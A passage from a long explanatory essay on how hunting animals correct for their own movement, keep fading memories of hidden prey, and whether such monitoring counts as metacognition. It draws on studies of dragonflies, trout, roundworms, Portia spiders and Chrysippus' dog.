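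### Correcting for the hunter's own movement

Suppose the pursuer with an N of 3 has eyes fixed to its body. When its line of sight to the prey swings left at 10 degrees a second, it turns left at 30, and its eyes turn with it. The image of the prey therefore drifts to the right at 20 degrees a second. If the pursuer multiplied that drift by 3, it would turn right at 60 degrees a second and lose its prey. It has to add its own 30 degrees of left turn to the 20 degrees of rightward drift to recover the line of sight's true rate of 10 degrees a second to the left. Even the simplest rule for interception therefore requires information about the hunter, though only about how fast it is turning.

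An animal can get this information by sensing the turn, for instance through organs of balance or sensors in its joints, or from the command that caused the turn. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it can send a copy, called an efference copy, to the areas that handle sensation. Many authors call this a corollary discharge, and *A primer on corollary discharges* describes the difference between the terms as subtle. A mechanism called an *internal forward model* uses the copy to predict how the movement will change sensory input. The brain subtracts this prediction from the actual input, and whatever remains probably comes from the outside world.

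Gently pushing the outer corner of one eye through the lid makes the scene appear to jump. The eye has moved without the usual command to its muscles, so the brain has no copy of a command with which to correct for the movement. When its own muscles move the eye, the image shifts just as much but the scene appears still.

According to the primer, these signals exist throughout the animal kingdom, including in nematode worms and crickets, where they mainly filter sensations and hold back reflexes. *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies* (Campbell, Lin and Krapp, 2025) describes an earlier proposal that insects have two layers of control, a stabilising loop inside an outer one. If a flying insect's inner loop opposed every unexpected rotation, it would also oppose every deliberate turn unless a copy of the command cancelled the expected part of the rotation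 signal.

Dragonflies provide some of the best evidence that a hunter predicts the effects of its own movement. Matteo Mischiati, Anthony Leonardo and colleagues used reflective markers and motion capture to track the heads and bodies of dragonflies chasing fruit flies and beads. According to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, where they did the work, the dragonflies made large turns even when the prey flew straight, lining themselves up to catch it from below. Those turns should have moved the prey's image off the sharpest part of the eye, but the dragonflies kept it there by turning their heads.

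*Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies* (Bomphrey, Nakata and colleagues, 2016) reports that the dragonfly's head lagged by only about 4 milliseconds. This is much shorter than the delays Fabian and colleagues measured in flies, and too short for the dragonfly to have seen the image slip and then corrected it. Bomphrey and colleagues conclude that dragonflies have a forward model of their own manoeuvres and a separate way of extrapolating the prey's motion. On Leonardo's account, the angle between head and body then tracks the prey's predicted movement, and the image slips across the eye only when the prey does something unexpected.

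The short lag doesn't prove that an efference copy is at work. *Active head control and its role in steering during dragonfly interception flights*, a conference abstract by Mischiati, Lin and colleagues, reported that the wobble of the dragonfly's body with each wingbeat disturbed the image most. The head cancelled this wobble with almost no delay, "suggesting a predictive or proprioceptive driving mechanism". Proprioception is the sensing of one's own posture and movement, so a very fast reflex from the body to the neck could also explain this result. Such a reflex is less likely to explain everything the head does. Bomphrey and colleagues note that the head also cancels the drift that arises as dragonfly and prey move past each other, which a sensor in the neck would not register.

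In *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey*, Martin, Sparks and colleagues (2024) tried to design a chase in which simple feedback would fail. They projected a moving dark dot above young rainbow trout in a flow tank, and the trout tried to eat it. When the dot got close, it abruptly changed direction by 26 to 45 degrees. The trout took about 42 milliseconds to respond, but still came within 1.5 cm of the dot, roughly their striking range for real food, in about 92% of 112 trials.

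Proportional navigation could not reproduce this. With a low N, the simulated fish reacted too weakly to the dot's turn, and with a high N it overcorrected and lost control. To match the real trout, N had to start high just after the dot turned and then fall as the chase went on. Extrapolating the rotation of the line of sight over the 42 milliseconds helped only a little, because that rotation mixes the prey's movement with the fish's own. The model that worked forecast the two separately:

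*predicted position of prey relative to fish = position when last seen + prey's movement since − fish's own movement since*

Suppose a trout is swimming forward at 50 cm a second, and the latest image its visual system has processed shows the prey 6 cm dead ahead and moving left at the same speed. In the 42 milliseconds since that image reached the eye, each has travelled 2.1 cm. The prey should now be 3.9 cm ahead and 2.1 cm to the left, or about 28 degrees left of the trout's heading. The model fish turns at a rate proportional to that angle, whereas a fish that steered for the prey's position in the delayed image would not turn.

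This model's misses were about as large as the real trout's, while both versions of proportional navigation missed by significantly more. The model worked best when it forecast about 42 milliseconds ahead, just enough to cover the delay, and worse when it forecast much further ahead. Martin and colleagues supposed that the trout estimate their own movement from an efference copy, probably in the cerebellum, but they did not record from the brain. Any other fast enough signal of that movement would fit the results equally well. All the trials may have come from as few as seven fish.

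### Is the correction a form of self-monitoring?

If any part of a chase involves self-monitoring, it is most likely the correction for the animal's own movement. The forward model takes motor commands as its input, and the subtraction takes the output of the eyes, so both meet the broad definition of monitoring. Unlike the torpedo, the system also predicts its own sensory input. According to the primer, scientists have implicated this mechanism in the feeling of being in control of one's actions. *Sharing the World*, a paper on the social side of consciousness, reports the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's suggestion that it might have a critical role in creating phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. A cricket could still have the signal without any such feeling, since these ideas concern only what the signal may contribute to in some animals.

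The natural reply is that the animal predicts its own sensory input only to locate things in the world. *Multiple mechanisms of response suppression to self-induced sensation during pursuit eye movements*, a study of human eye movements, similarly says that the brain has to account for sensations it causes itself "to accurately signal external events". The trout takes its own movement into account only to subtract its effect, and the result is a first-order representation of where the prey is. In the same way, a surveyor who subtracts the height of the tripod is still measuring the hill.

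This reply works for the final estimate, but the animal also has to predict something about itself to reach it, just as the surveyor had to measure the tripod. A forward model that predicts how an image will shift is wrong if the image stays put, even if the estimate of the prey happens to be right. If the prediction is about an image sliding across an eye, it represents a bodily event, much as an estimate of neck angle represents a bodily state, and is still first-order. If it is about what the animal's visual system will register, it comes closer to representing a perception. The paths of flies, dragonflies and trout fit both readings.

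The reply is harder to defend when the animal learns. Martin and colleagues point out that zebrafish can update their forward models through experience. If a tail stroke carries a fish less far than its model predicted, the fish can use the mismatch to correct the model as well as its estimate of where something is. It is then using a signal of how well one of its own processes is working to improve that process. Theories of metacognition differ on whether this use makes the signal *about* the process.

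On the most generous reading, the hunter predicts how its view will change when it moves. This would help a fox distinguish a vole that darts left from one that only seems to because the fox has turned its head right, but it would not give the fox a representation of not seeing the vole. If the fox predicts that the vole will appear at the end of the log and it doesn't, the mismatch could simply mean that the vole is somewhere else. These predictions also cover only a short time, 42 milliseconds in the trout model and about half a second in the dragonfly's neuron, so they cannot explain why a fox keeps circling a log.

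## How memory can make a hunter search, turn back or give up

A fox can keep circling a log long after it can no longer predict the vole's path. To keep searching there, it needs some lasting record of the vole, and it could also leave because that record fades. This is memory-driven switching, in which an animal changes its behaviour because its stored record of the target, or of the time since contact with it, has changed.

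### A trace that fades

Suppose the fox stores the place where it last saw the vole, together with a trace that starts at a strength of 1 and then fades:

*strength of trace = exp(−t/T)*

Here *t* is the time since the last sighting, and a larger *T* makes the trace fade more slowly. The fox needs only three rules:

1. While the vole is in view, chase it and keep the trace at 1.
2. When the vole is out of view, search near the stored place, and turn back after straying more than a few metres from it.
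3. When the trace falls below a threshold, leave.

If *T* is 10 seconds, the trace falls to 0.61 after 5 seconds and 0.37 after 10. With a threshold of 0.2, the fox leaves after about 16 seconds (10 × ln(1/0.2)).

The fox gives up its search without any abrupt change inside it. The trace drops by about 0.02 in the last second of the search, compared with nearly 0.1 in the first. Someone watching through binoculars would see the fox look behind both ends of the log, wander towards a hedge, come back, look again and then trot away. They would probably report that it had second thoughts at the hedge and finally realised it had lost the vole. "Realised" seems the right word because the search stops abruptly and nothing outside the fox stopped it.

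Small changes to the numbers can make the fox seem to show good judgement. If it glimpses the vole's tail 12 seconds into the search, the trace goes back to 1 and the fox stays until 28 seconds. If hunger lowers the threshold to 0.1, a fox that sees nothing more stays for 23 seconds, and an observer might say it is harder to convince that the vole has gone.

The rule for leaving takes the strength of a memory as its input, so it counts as monitoring in the broad sense. But the strength of the trace could equally represent the chance that the vole is still there. Suppose hidden voles slip away unseen at random moments, after 10 seconds on average. The chance that this one is still behind the log after *t* seconds is then exp(−t/10), which is also the formula for the trace. A fox that leaves when the trace falls to 0.2 leaves when the chance that the vole is still there is one in five. On this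 interpretation, the trace is a first-order representation, and it would be inaccurate if voles usually stayed put for an hour.

Real animals keep some record of things they can no longer see. Adult cats, dogs and many other species will look for an object where they saw it hidden, according to *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy*. In *Duration of dogs' (Canis familiaris) working memory in search for disappearing objects* (2002), dogs watched an object disappear behind a box and had to wait before they could search. Their accuracy fell as the wait grew longer, but was still better than chance after 240 seconds, the longest wait tested. When the dogs chose wrongly, they tended to choose a box near the right one. With a *T* of 10 seconds, almost none of the trace would remain after four minutes, so the fox's 16 seconds are only an illustration. The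 experiments also measured where dogs searched, and a dog might lose interest in the right box while still remembering it.

### Searching where food turned up before

Ecologists have studied rules much like the fox's three for at least 80 years under the name *area-restricted search*. Dorfman, Hills and Scharf (2022), in *A guide to area‐restricted search*, define it as switching between wide-ranging travel and concentrated local search in response to finding food or expecting to find it. A ladybird that has found no aphids walks quickly in fairly straight lines. Once it finds some, it slows down and turns often, which keeps it in the same small area. After a while without aphids, it goes back to walking quickly in fairly straight lines.

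This works because prey often comes in clumps, so finding one aphid suggests that others are nearby. Where food is evenly spaced, an animal that finds one item probably won't find another close by, and does better to move on. The longer an animal has gone since its last find, the more likely it is to end the local search, although hungry animals persist for longer. In some foraging models, the decision to leave depends only on the time since the last find, which is the fox's rule without the exponential.

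Animals search in a similar way for a single target, such as the one vole the fox is after. Desert ants that don't find their nest entrance where it should be walk in spirals around that spot. In an experiment that Dorfman and colleagues describe, honeybees learned to fly straight to a feeder near their hive. After the researchers took the feeder away, the bees searched the area for some time, then gave up and went home. They may have concluded that the feeder had gone, but a fading memory trace could also explain why they left.

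An animal's track doesn't always reveal whether memory is involved. In a *Lévy walk*, an animal picks each direction at random and mixes many short steps with a few very long ones. The track can look identical to one left by area-restricted search, but the animal's last meal has no effect on how it moves. To distinguish the two, researchers have to know where the food was and check whether the animal turned more often just after finding some.

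Even protists, which are mostly single-celled, use area-restricted search, so it does not require a nervous system, let alone a representation of one's own seeing. That does not settle how a fox does it. People asked to list all the animals they can think of follow the same pattern, naming a group of related animals and moving to another group when they run out. Someone who has run out of farm animals may well notice, but the search pattern is the same whether or not the searcher does.

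### Does a worm decide to give up?

The best data on giving up come from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm one millimetre long with 302 neurons. It eats bacteria, so it does not hunt as a fox does, but researchers can film hundreds of worms searching for food. A worm moved from food to a bare plate at first turns often and stays in one area. Haley and Chalasani (2024), in *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis*, give the usual account, in which the turns gradually become rarer and the worm is searching widely after about 15 minutes. They write that worms broaden their search "as they learn that food is not nearby". Some researchers have proposed instead that each worm gathers evidence about the lack of food until it has enough to trigger a sudden switch.

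Margolis and Gordus (2025), in *A stochastic explanation for observed local-to-global foraging states in Caenorhabditis elegans*, asked whether there is any such switch. They reanalysed recordings of 1,631 worms, which an earlier team had tracked for 45 minutes after taking them off food. That team had judged by eye that about half the worms made a single sudden change. Margolis and Gordus fitted two straight lines to each worm's running total of turns and measured how much the slope changed where the lines met. The results ranged continuously from sharp changes to hardly any, rather than falling into the two groups expected if some worms decided and others didn't.

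They then simulated worms that never decide anything. In each simulated worm, the rate of turning falls smoothly:

*turns per minute = 1.49 × exp(−0.11t) + 0.19*

with *t* in minutes. The average rate starts at about 1.7 turns a minute and falls to about 0.7 after 10 minutes and 0.4 after 20. (Real worms start at different rates, so the researchers gave each simulated worm a starting rate drawn at random from the real ones.) The rate fixes only how likely a turn is at each moment, and chance does the rest. A worm following the average curve has about a 16% chance of making no turns at all between the tenth minute and the thirteenth. If it had been turning steadily until then, an observer would see a worm that had suddenly made up its mind.

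Margolis and Gordus fitted their simulation only to the average worm, but it produced individuals that seemed to switch, individuals that didn't, and everything in between, in much the same mixture as the real worms. Sudden changes appeared even when they held the rate constant. They also simulated worms that truly switched, dropping from the high rate to the low rate in one step at a random moment. These worms had the same average curve, but individually they fell into two distinct groups and matched the real worms significantly less well.

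This is good evidence against a simple two-speed switch, though a switch with steps of different sizes in different worms might fit better. The timing of the smooth model's apparent changes didn't quite match that of the real worms' changes, perhaps because real worms also turn when they cross one another's chemical trails. The model implies that one worm, tested many times, would sometimes seem to switch and sometimes not. The model would be wrong if some worms switched every time and others never did.

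Margolis and Gordus interpret the falling quantity as a memory of the last meal, with a half-life of about 10 minutes (the rate in their formula gives a little over 6). The quantity may reflect more than one process in the worm. After the worm leaves food, both the activity of certain sensory neurons and their influence on the neurons that hold back turning fade.

The fox's search ends at a definite moment, when the memory trace crosses a threshold. The simulated worm needs no threshold because the trace only makes turns less likely, and "giving up" is an observer's name for a long gap between turns. Watching one fox at one log couldn't distinguish these mechanisms. That took well over a thousand worms and a comparison of how individuals varied.

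### What a jumping spider remembers

A single fading number cannot explain the behaviour of *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that prefer to eat other spiders and often take a roundabout route to reach them. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which a spider climbed a tower and saw two boxes, one with lures made from dead prey spiders and the other with pieces of leaf. Both boxes were too far away to jump to, and the apparatus stood in water, which *Portia* avoids. To reach the prey, the spider had to climb down, walk directly away from it, and choose the walkway that led to the right box rather than the other one. The experimenters removed all the lures and leaves as soon as the spider left the tower, so it could not check where the prey was along the way.

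The spiders chose the correct walkway 251 times and the wrong one 15 times. Each spider had only one trial and had never seen the apparatus, so it could not have learned the route by trial and error. These counts may include species other than *Portia*, since *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* (Earl, 2023) reports that the detour test covered fifteen species of spider-eating jumping spiders.

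Cross and colleagues conclude that the spider plans its route before it sets off. Others doubt that detours like this require a representation of the hidden goal. In *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017) describe how an animal could instead get round an obstacle step by step, by following walls or scanning what is in front of it. A robot version of a test for chicks lends this some support. Each robot faced a goal behind a barrier, then had to turn away and enter one of four compartments, two of which led to the goal. Robots with no built-in map chose correctly in 22 of 24 cases, compared with about 12 expected from guessing.

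The spiders' test is harder to explain in this way, because once the lures were gone, the two walkways gave the spiders no cue for choosing between them. The spiders must have remembered something they had seen from the tower, though it might have been less than a plan. A spider could trace the walkway back from the prey with its eyes while still on the tower, and then remember only which pole to head for, with no picture of the prey at the end.

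Other experiments test whether the spider remembers the prey itself. Experimenters showed a spider a lure for 30 seconds, then hid the lure behind a shutter for 90 seconds while the spider waited, facing the shutter. When the shutter rose, the spider saw either the same prey or a different one. Significantly fewer spiders attacked if the prey had changed to another species or colour. Turning the same prey to a new angle made no detectable difference, so the spiders weren't simply responding to any change in what they saw.

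The researchers also changed the number of prey. The spider looked at a group of lures from one tower, then made a detour to a second tower, from which it could see them again up to 21 minutes later. Spiders were less inclined to finish the detour if the number of lures had changed between one and two or between two and three, in either direction. Changing the size or layout of the lures while their number stayed the same had no significant effect. A change between three and four, or three and six, also had no significant effect, so *Portia* seems to distinguish between one, two, and three or more.

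These results are strong evidence that *Portia* holds a representation of what its prey is like, in addition to some record of the route to it. They don't show that the spider represents its own seeing or remembering. A spider that hesitates when the shutter rises has compared what it sees with what it stored, and the result could be "this is different prey" or "this is not what I remember seeing". Only the second is a higher-order representation, but either would make the spider hesitate. The 90-second wait is also ambiguous, because the spider may stay because it knows that its view is blocked or because a trace of the prey hasn't yet faded. Earl adds that working memory need not be conscious in humans, so finding it in a spider is no evidence that the spider is conscious.

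*Portia* also changes its method after a failure. Cross and colleagues describe spiders stranded on an island in a tray of water, which could set off by leaping or swimming. The experimenters decided at random which method would work, and made waves with a plastic scoop to push the spider forwards or back. Spiders usually repeated a method that had brought them forwards, and tried the other if they ended up back on the island. A spider could do this by storing what it last did and whether it made progress; it need not have realised that its method wasn't working.

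### Chrysippus' dog

A hunter can also learn from searching and finding nothing. The most famous example is a dog that the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus described in the third century BC. His own account is lost, but Aberdein, in *Logic for Dogs*, quotes the version of the later sceptic Sextus Empiricus. A dog chasing its quarry reaches a place where three roads meet. It sniffs at two of them, finds no scent, and rushes down the third without sniffing. Chrysippus said that the dog "in effect reasons" that its quarry took one of the three roads, did not take the first or the second, and therefore took the third. Logicians call this inference a *disjunctive syllogism*.

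Scholars at Cambridge debated the dog before King James in 1615. One of them, Matthew Wren, objected that the dog had just smelled the quarry on the third road from where it stood. This may be true of some dogs, but it doesn't explain what a dog would need in its head to get from failing on two roads to choosing the third. Aristotle had already allowed for a middle answer. On Aberdein's account, he thought animals could reason in a rudimentary way about how things appear to them, but denied that they were aware of doing it.

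In *Chrysippus' dog as a case study in non-linguistic cognition*, Rescorla (2009) draws on robotics to argue that probabilistic reasoning over a map would explain the dog's behaviour as well as a syllogism would. A companion paper, *Cognitive maps and the language of thought* (2009), stresses that such maps have a geometric structure, not a logical one. The dog would have a map with a probability attached to each road, and finding no scent on a road would lower that road's probability without the dog needing the thought "the hare did not go this way".

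Suppose the hare is equally likely to have taken each of the three roads. The dog detects the hare's scent 90% of the time on the road the hare took, and never detects a scent that isn't there. If the dog sniffs a road and smells nothing, it should multiply that road's probability by 0.1, the chance of missing a scent that is there, then scale all three probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the dog detected the scent only half the time, it should multiply by 0.5 instead.

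| | Road 1 | Road 2 | Road 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sniffing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 90% nose, nothing on road 1 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 90% nose, nothing on roads 1 and 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 50% nose, nothing on road 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50% nose, nothing on roads 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In general, if the nose detects scent with probability *d*, the third road ends up with a probability of 1/(1 + 2(1 − *d*)). This probability is 1 when *d* is 1, as in the syllogism, and stays at one in three when *d* is 0.

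The same arithmetic can make a dog turn back or give up. If it sniffs the third road and finds nothing there either, the hare is again equally likely to have taken any of the three, and it makes sense to go back to the first. An observer would say that the dog doubted its own nose. Suppose there was a 10% chance from the start that the hare had left the roads. If the dog detects the scent on the right road 90% of the time, one empty sniff at each road raises that chance to 53%, and the dog might as well give up. If it detects the scent only 50% of the time, the chance rises only to 18%, and another round of sniffing is worthwhile.

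In *Distinguishing logic from association in the solution of an invisible displacement task* (2001), Watson, Gergely and colleagues tested real dogs and children on a version of the three roads that used screens instead. The experimenters moved an object in a container behind three screens in turn, then showed that the container was empty. After finding nothing behind two screens, the 19 dogs tended to slow down on their way to the last, whereas the 24 children, aged four to six, tended to speed up, as if surer that the object was there. Tsiourti ran two further experiments in *Food vs. Toy* (2023), and dogs again tended to slow down as they approached the last screen, whether they were looking for food or a toy.

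Watson and colleagues had predicted the slowing from *extinction*, the weakening of a response that repeatedly goes unrewarded. A fading memory trace would also predict it, if a dog's speed depends on how strong the trace is. The slowing is evidence against the dogs using the syllogism. It is also evidence against their using probabilities, since two empty screens should make the third more likely even if the object might be somewhere else. But speed is an imperfect measure of what a dog expects, because a dog could think the third screen is the most likely place and still slow down as it loses interest in the game.

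### Is the nose's reliability in the dog's mind?

Rescorla's explanation does not require the dog to reason logically. The probabilities are about the hare, but the 90% is about how well one of the dog's own senses works. If the dog has to represent that figure to do the calculation, its search involves a representation of its own perception, which neither the fading trace nor the spider's memory of its prey seemed to require.

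The dog may not have to represent how reliable its nose is. It could simply have a fixed tendency, set by evolution or long experience, to cut a road's probability to a tenth after an empty sniff. In his later book *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, Rescorla argues that when a probabilistic model explains behaviour well, there is good reason to think that it describes real mental states, at least approximately. This would support the view that the dog has real degrees of belief about the roads, but it would leave open whether the 90% is another state of the dog or only the size of the change from one state to the next.

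The difference would show if a cold cut the dog's chance of detecting a scent from 90% to 50%. A dog with the old figure built in would still act as if the third road had an 83% chance of being right and rush down it, although the true chance was now 50%. A dog that kept track of how well its nose was working would give less weight to finding no scent on the other roads, and might sniff the third before committing itself. The third road is the best single choice in both cases, so the dogs can be told apart only by whether they stop to sniff it.

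A dog that sniffed twice on dry, windy days, when scent is hard to pick up, might be representing the weather rather than the reliability of its own nose. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to make the sense itself less reliable while leaving the scene unchanged, as some tests that let animals look before choosing try to do.

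## When monitoring counts as metacognition: the main positions

A dog that trusted its nose less when it had a cold would be using information about one of its own senses. The main disagreement about whether this would be metacognition is over whether a monitoring process must also represent the process it monitors. An autofocus camera is a useful test case, because it monitors its own image and hardly anyone thinks it has a mind.

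Many cameras focus by contrast. Brightness changes more abruptly from one point to the next in a sharp image than in a blurred one. The camera's processor turns these differences into a single score for the image, moves the lens slightly, and calculates the score again. The lens keeps moving the same way if the score has risen, reverses if it has fallen, and stops when the score peaks. If the subject moves and the image blurs, the score drops and the process starts again. In front of a blank wall, the lens may run back and forth without settling, which photographers call "hunting".

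The fox at the log also responds to a poor view by moving until it gets a better one. Anyone who defines metacognition has to decide whether the camera meets the definition, whether the fox does, and why.

### Above and about

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, hold that a metacognitive process must represent the process it monitors, following the usual definition in research on humans. They call one process *above* another if it controls or adjusts the other, but *about* another only if it represents the other. Attention is above perception, since it affects what an animal perceives and how well, but nobody regards attention as a form of metacognition.

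Attention mostly controls other processes, so it is not an obvious example of monitoring. Carruthers and Williams also discuss the system that decides what deserves attention. While a fox stares at a log, this system keeps checking the sights and sounds that the fox is not attending to. If something rustles on the left, the system rates the rustle as relevant and may shift the fox's attention to it. The system takes its input from hearing, so it monitors hearing by the broad definition, even though it represents only the rustle and other things in the fox's surroundings, not the fox's hearing of them.

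An animal could meet this requirement by representing its own seeing without concepts, much as people see shades of colour that they have no concept for. It could also represent its seeing without recognising it as seeing. Carruthers and Williams compare this to someone in a forest who thinks "That might be dangerous" about a shadowy shape that is in fact a bear. The thought is about the bear even though the person hasn't recognised it as one. A fox could likewise represent its failure to see the vole without any notion of what seeing is, but some state of the fox would have to be about that failure.

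The camera is harder to exclude on these grounds than the rustle detector. Its contrast score doesn't depend on what the picture shows, so a sharp picture of a vole can score the same as a sharp picture of a boot. The score therefore seems to be about the picture itself. Carruthers and Williams can reply that a picture in a camera is not a mental state, so nothing about it could be cognition about cognition. But the human eye also adjusts its lens when the image on the retina blurs, and that image is an early stage of seeing. To exclude this reflex as well, they would have to say that the retinal image comes too early to count as a mental state. This is plausible, but the answer then depends on where in the visual system the mind begins.

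### Searching from a question

Someone who looks behind a log for a lost ball will usually explain that they didn't know where it was and wanted to know. This explanation refers to two higher-order states, a belief about the person's own ignorance and a desire for knowledge. If the same explanation applied to the fox, Augustine would be right. *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024) points out that if curiosity is defined by such states, either cats and rats are not curious or they have a capacity for self-awareness that nobody has found evidence of.

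Carruthers and Williams think the ordinary explanation is wrong even for people. In their view, an animal searches because it has a questioning attitude, a motivating state rather like an emotion, whose content is a question about the world. Just as fear makes an animal want to run before it has made any plan, a questioning attitude makes it want to approach and look. In one of their examples, a hungry bird that stores food searches its memory for a store. If nothing comes up, the failure prompts the question of where food is, which sends the bird out to look. They also imagine a foraging bear moved by the question of what is under a log.

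The fox's search would go like this:

1. The fox wants the vole and needs a location to get to it.
2. Neither its eyes nor its memory supplies one.
3. This failure triggers a state with the content *where the vole is*.
4. That state makes the fox turn its head, walk round the log and look under it.
5. The fox comes to believe that the vole is in the hedge, and the state switches off.

On the questioning account, the fox never represents its own seeing or not seeing. Not seeing the vole causes it to search, just as lack of sleep can make people irritable whether or not they have noticed that they are short of sleep. This contradicts the second step of Augustine's argument, that a beast could not turn its eye to look for something unless it perceived that it was not seeing it.

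There is good evidence that animals want information for its own sake. Pigeons and monkeys will give up part of a food reward to find out a few seconds early whether it is coming, even though knowing does not affect their chances of getting it. Ten-month-old infants who have seen an object apparently pass through a solid wall will bang it on a surface, as if checking that it is solid. Hunger alone explains neither result. But infants might bang the object either because they are moved by a question about it (is it solid?) or because they want something about their own knowledge (to *know* whether it is solid), so these findings do not show that the question is what motivates them.

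The most problematic step in the account is the third, where the failure to find a location triggers the question. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, a later paper, explains why. Emotions start with an appraisal, as when an animal appraises something as dangerous and becomes afraid. A questioning attitude would seem to start with the animal appraising itself as ignorant, and that appraisal would be metacognitive.

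According to the paper, Carruthers has given two answers. In 2018 he argued that ignorance can cause curiosity without anything representing that ignorance. The paper illustrates this with a chimpanzee who hears a high-ranking male threaten the alpha male. One group of neurons in her brain represents the alpha winning the fight, and another represents his rival winning. Activity in each group builds as evidence comes in, and each group inhibits the other. If neither reaches the level needed for a prediction, she becomes curious and watches. But this competition would count as a failure only after some time limit had passed, whereas curiosity often starts almost at once.

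In 2021 Carruthers therefore proposed a separate group of neurons whose activity signals ignorance. This group races against the others, and if it wins, the animal becomes curious. Psychologists had already used a similar model to explain how people decide quickly that a string of letters is *not* a word. Carruthers accepts that the signal represents ignorance, because carrying information about ignorance is part of its function. He also accepts that this makes the appraisal metacognitive, but calls it "innocently so", because the signal has only this one job and an animal can have it without any notion of a mind.

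By Carruthers and Williams's 2019 standard, a fox with such a signal would have a higher-order representation. That restores part of Augustine's second step, because something in the fox would register that the fox lacks an answer. But it would not register that the eyes have failed, and the fox itself would not have to be aware of anything. This standard also makes the camera harder to exclude. If a signal represents whatever it has the job of carrying information about, the contrast score represents the sharpness of the camera's own image, and the only remaining reason to exclude the camera is that it has no mental states to represent.

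*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* then drops questions from its account of curiosity. A question like "what is around here?" seems to be either answered or unanswered, but a young rat's urge to explore a new maze fades gradually as it learns the layout. It also seems unlikely that a bee has general concepts such as *what* and *where*. On the motoric account, the signal of ignorance directly produces urges to approach, sniff and look, and makes those actions seem attractive. The argument about gradual fading works better for exploring than for hunting, since a fox that wants to know where one vole is will usually either find out or not.

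Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, defends the older idea that curiosity is a desire for knowledge, but without requiring animals to reflect on their minds. Nagel argues that surprise acts as a reward, and because animals learn when events violate their expectations, an appetite for surprise amounts to a desire to gain knowledge. Random static on a television contains far more information, in the technical sense, than most scenes, but a curious animal would soon lose interest because there is nothing in it to learn. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* would describe the same animal as having a drive whose function is to gain knowledge. It compares this drive to hunger, which has the function of getting nutrients, although a hungry animal may simply aim to eat the food in front of it. A fox could fit both descriptions.

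### The gatekeeper

A group of comparative psychologists including J. David Smith, Justin Couchman and Michael Beran has long argued that animals monitor their own uncertainty. Part of their case is that Carruthers described a metacognitive mechanism without admitting it.

In 2008 Carruthers tried to explain the animal experiments using only beliefs and desires of different strengths. An animal that always acted on its strongest plan would do badly when two plans were nearly tied, because small fluctuations would decide between them. He therefore suggested that some species have a *gatekeeper*, which stops the animal from acting when conflicting plans are too close in strength and makes it gather more information. Suppose the fox's plan to run to the left end of the log has a strength of 0.52, its plan to run to the right end has 0.48, and the gatekeeper requires a difference of at least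 0.2. The fox stays put and looks again. If it then glimpses a movement on the left and the strengths change to 0.8 and 0.2, it runs left.

Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2009), in *Metacognition is Prior*, reply that this is metacognition, because the gatekeeper assesses whether the outputs of first-order thinking can produce a correct response and changes the animal's whole strategy if they can't. They think this is useful in just the way all theorists have expected metacognition to be.

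Carruthers replies that arguments of this kind confuse two kinds of process. His *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, a comment on a later paper by Smith, Couchman and Beran, distinguishes *executive* processes, which monitor and control other processes, from *metarepresentational* ones, which represent them. He agrees that the experiments with monkeys and apes provide strong evidence of executive control. He urges both sides to stop using the word "metacognition" and to study the two kinds of process separately. On this view, the gatekeeper would be an executive process that monitors and controls the fox's plans without representing them.

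Suppose the vole is in plain view at the left end of the log, but a quirk of the fox's brain has left its two plans nearly tied, so the gatekeeper holds the fox back. The gatekeeper's state is mistaken if it means "it is unclear where the vole is", but correct if it means "these plans are close". Couchman and colleagues' view requires it to mean something closer to "these plans are unreliable", but the mechanism that Carruthers described responds only to a small difference between two strengths. Similarly, a pair of scales that sticks when the weights are nearly equal does not assess its own reliability. An animal that learned to demand a bigger difference after a run of failures would be a better example of metacognition, because it would be treating closeness as a sign of probable error.

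Couchman and colleagues also need a way to exclude the camera, whose processor checks whether the output of another process is good enough and, if it isn't, refocuses instead of taking a picture. They define metacognition as a controlled *cognitive* process, so they can deny that the camera has any cognition to check. The fox would qualify if a gatekeeper held it back at the log, but not if it merely ran to the most likely place, looked and ran to the next one. An observer watching from a distance might find it hard to tell which was happening. Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, objects to theories that separate metacognition from consciousness, and also refuses to identify metacognition with the gatekeeper.

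### Feelings about one's own thinking

Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, agrees with Carruthers that feelings do not metarepresent anything, but she doesn't accept that metacognition has to. Her account of procedural metacognition, the kind that works through feelings, relies on the psychologist Asher Koriat's finding that people judge whether they will remember something mostly from features of the mental processing, such as how soon an answer starts to come, how long it takes, and how many alternatives come up with it. These are features of the *vehicle*, the activity that carries a thought, not of the thought's content. Similarly, someone on the phone can tell from the crackle that the line is bad without following what the caller is saying. *How does metacognition work?*, a post on a philosophy blog, adds that the brain can use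 the coherence of its own activity in this way, since lasting incoherence predicts failure.

People are not conscious of these cues, but on Proust's account the cues produce a conscious feeling, such as a feeling of being right or of uncertainty, which influences what the person does next. The brain then compares its confidence with the outcome and adjusts the cues it relies on. A quick look into the dark gap under the log might produce weak, slow and disordered activity in the fox's visual system. The fox would feel uneasy about the gap and look again, without thinking about the first look.

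Carruthers objects that this trivialises metacognition, because movement control and many other systems that predict and correct themselves would count. Proust replies with two restrictions. First, the whole animal must do the monitoring, through feelings that it can follow or ignore, whereas automatic monitoring controls behaviour without such feelings. Second, the monitoring must serve an informational goal, such as remembering or finding out. An animal about to leap normally assesses whether it can jump, not whether it knows enough about the situation to jump. These restrictions exclude the camera, which feels nothing and cannot disregard its contrast score. They also exclude the trout's correction for its own swimming, even if the trout learns from its errors.

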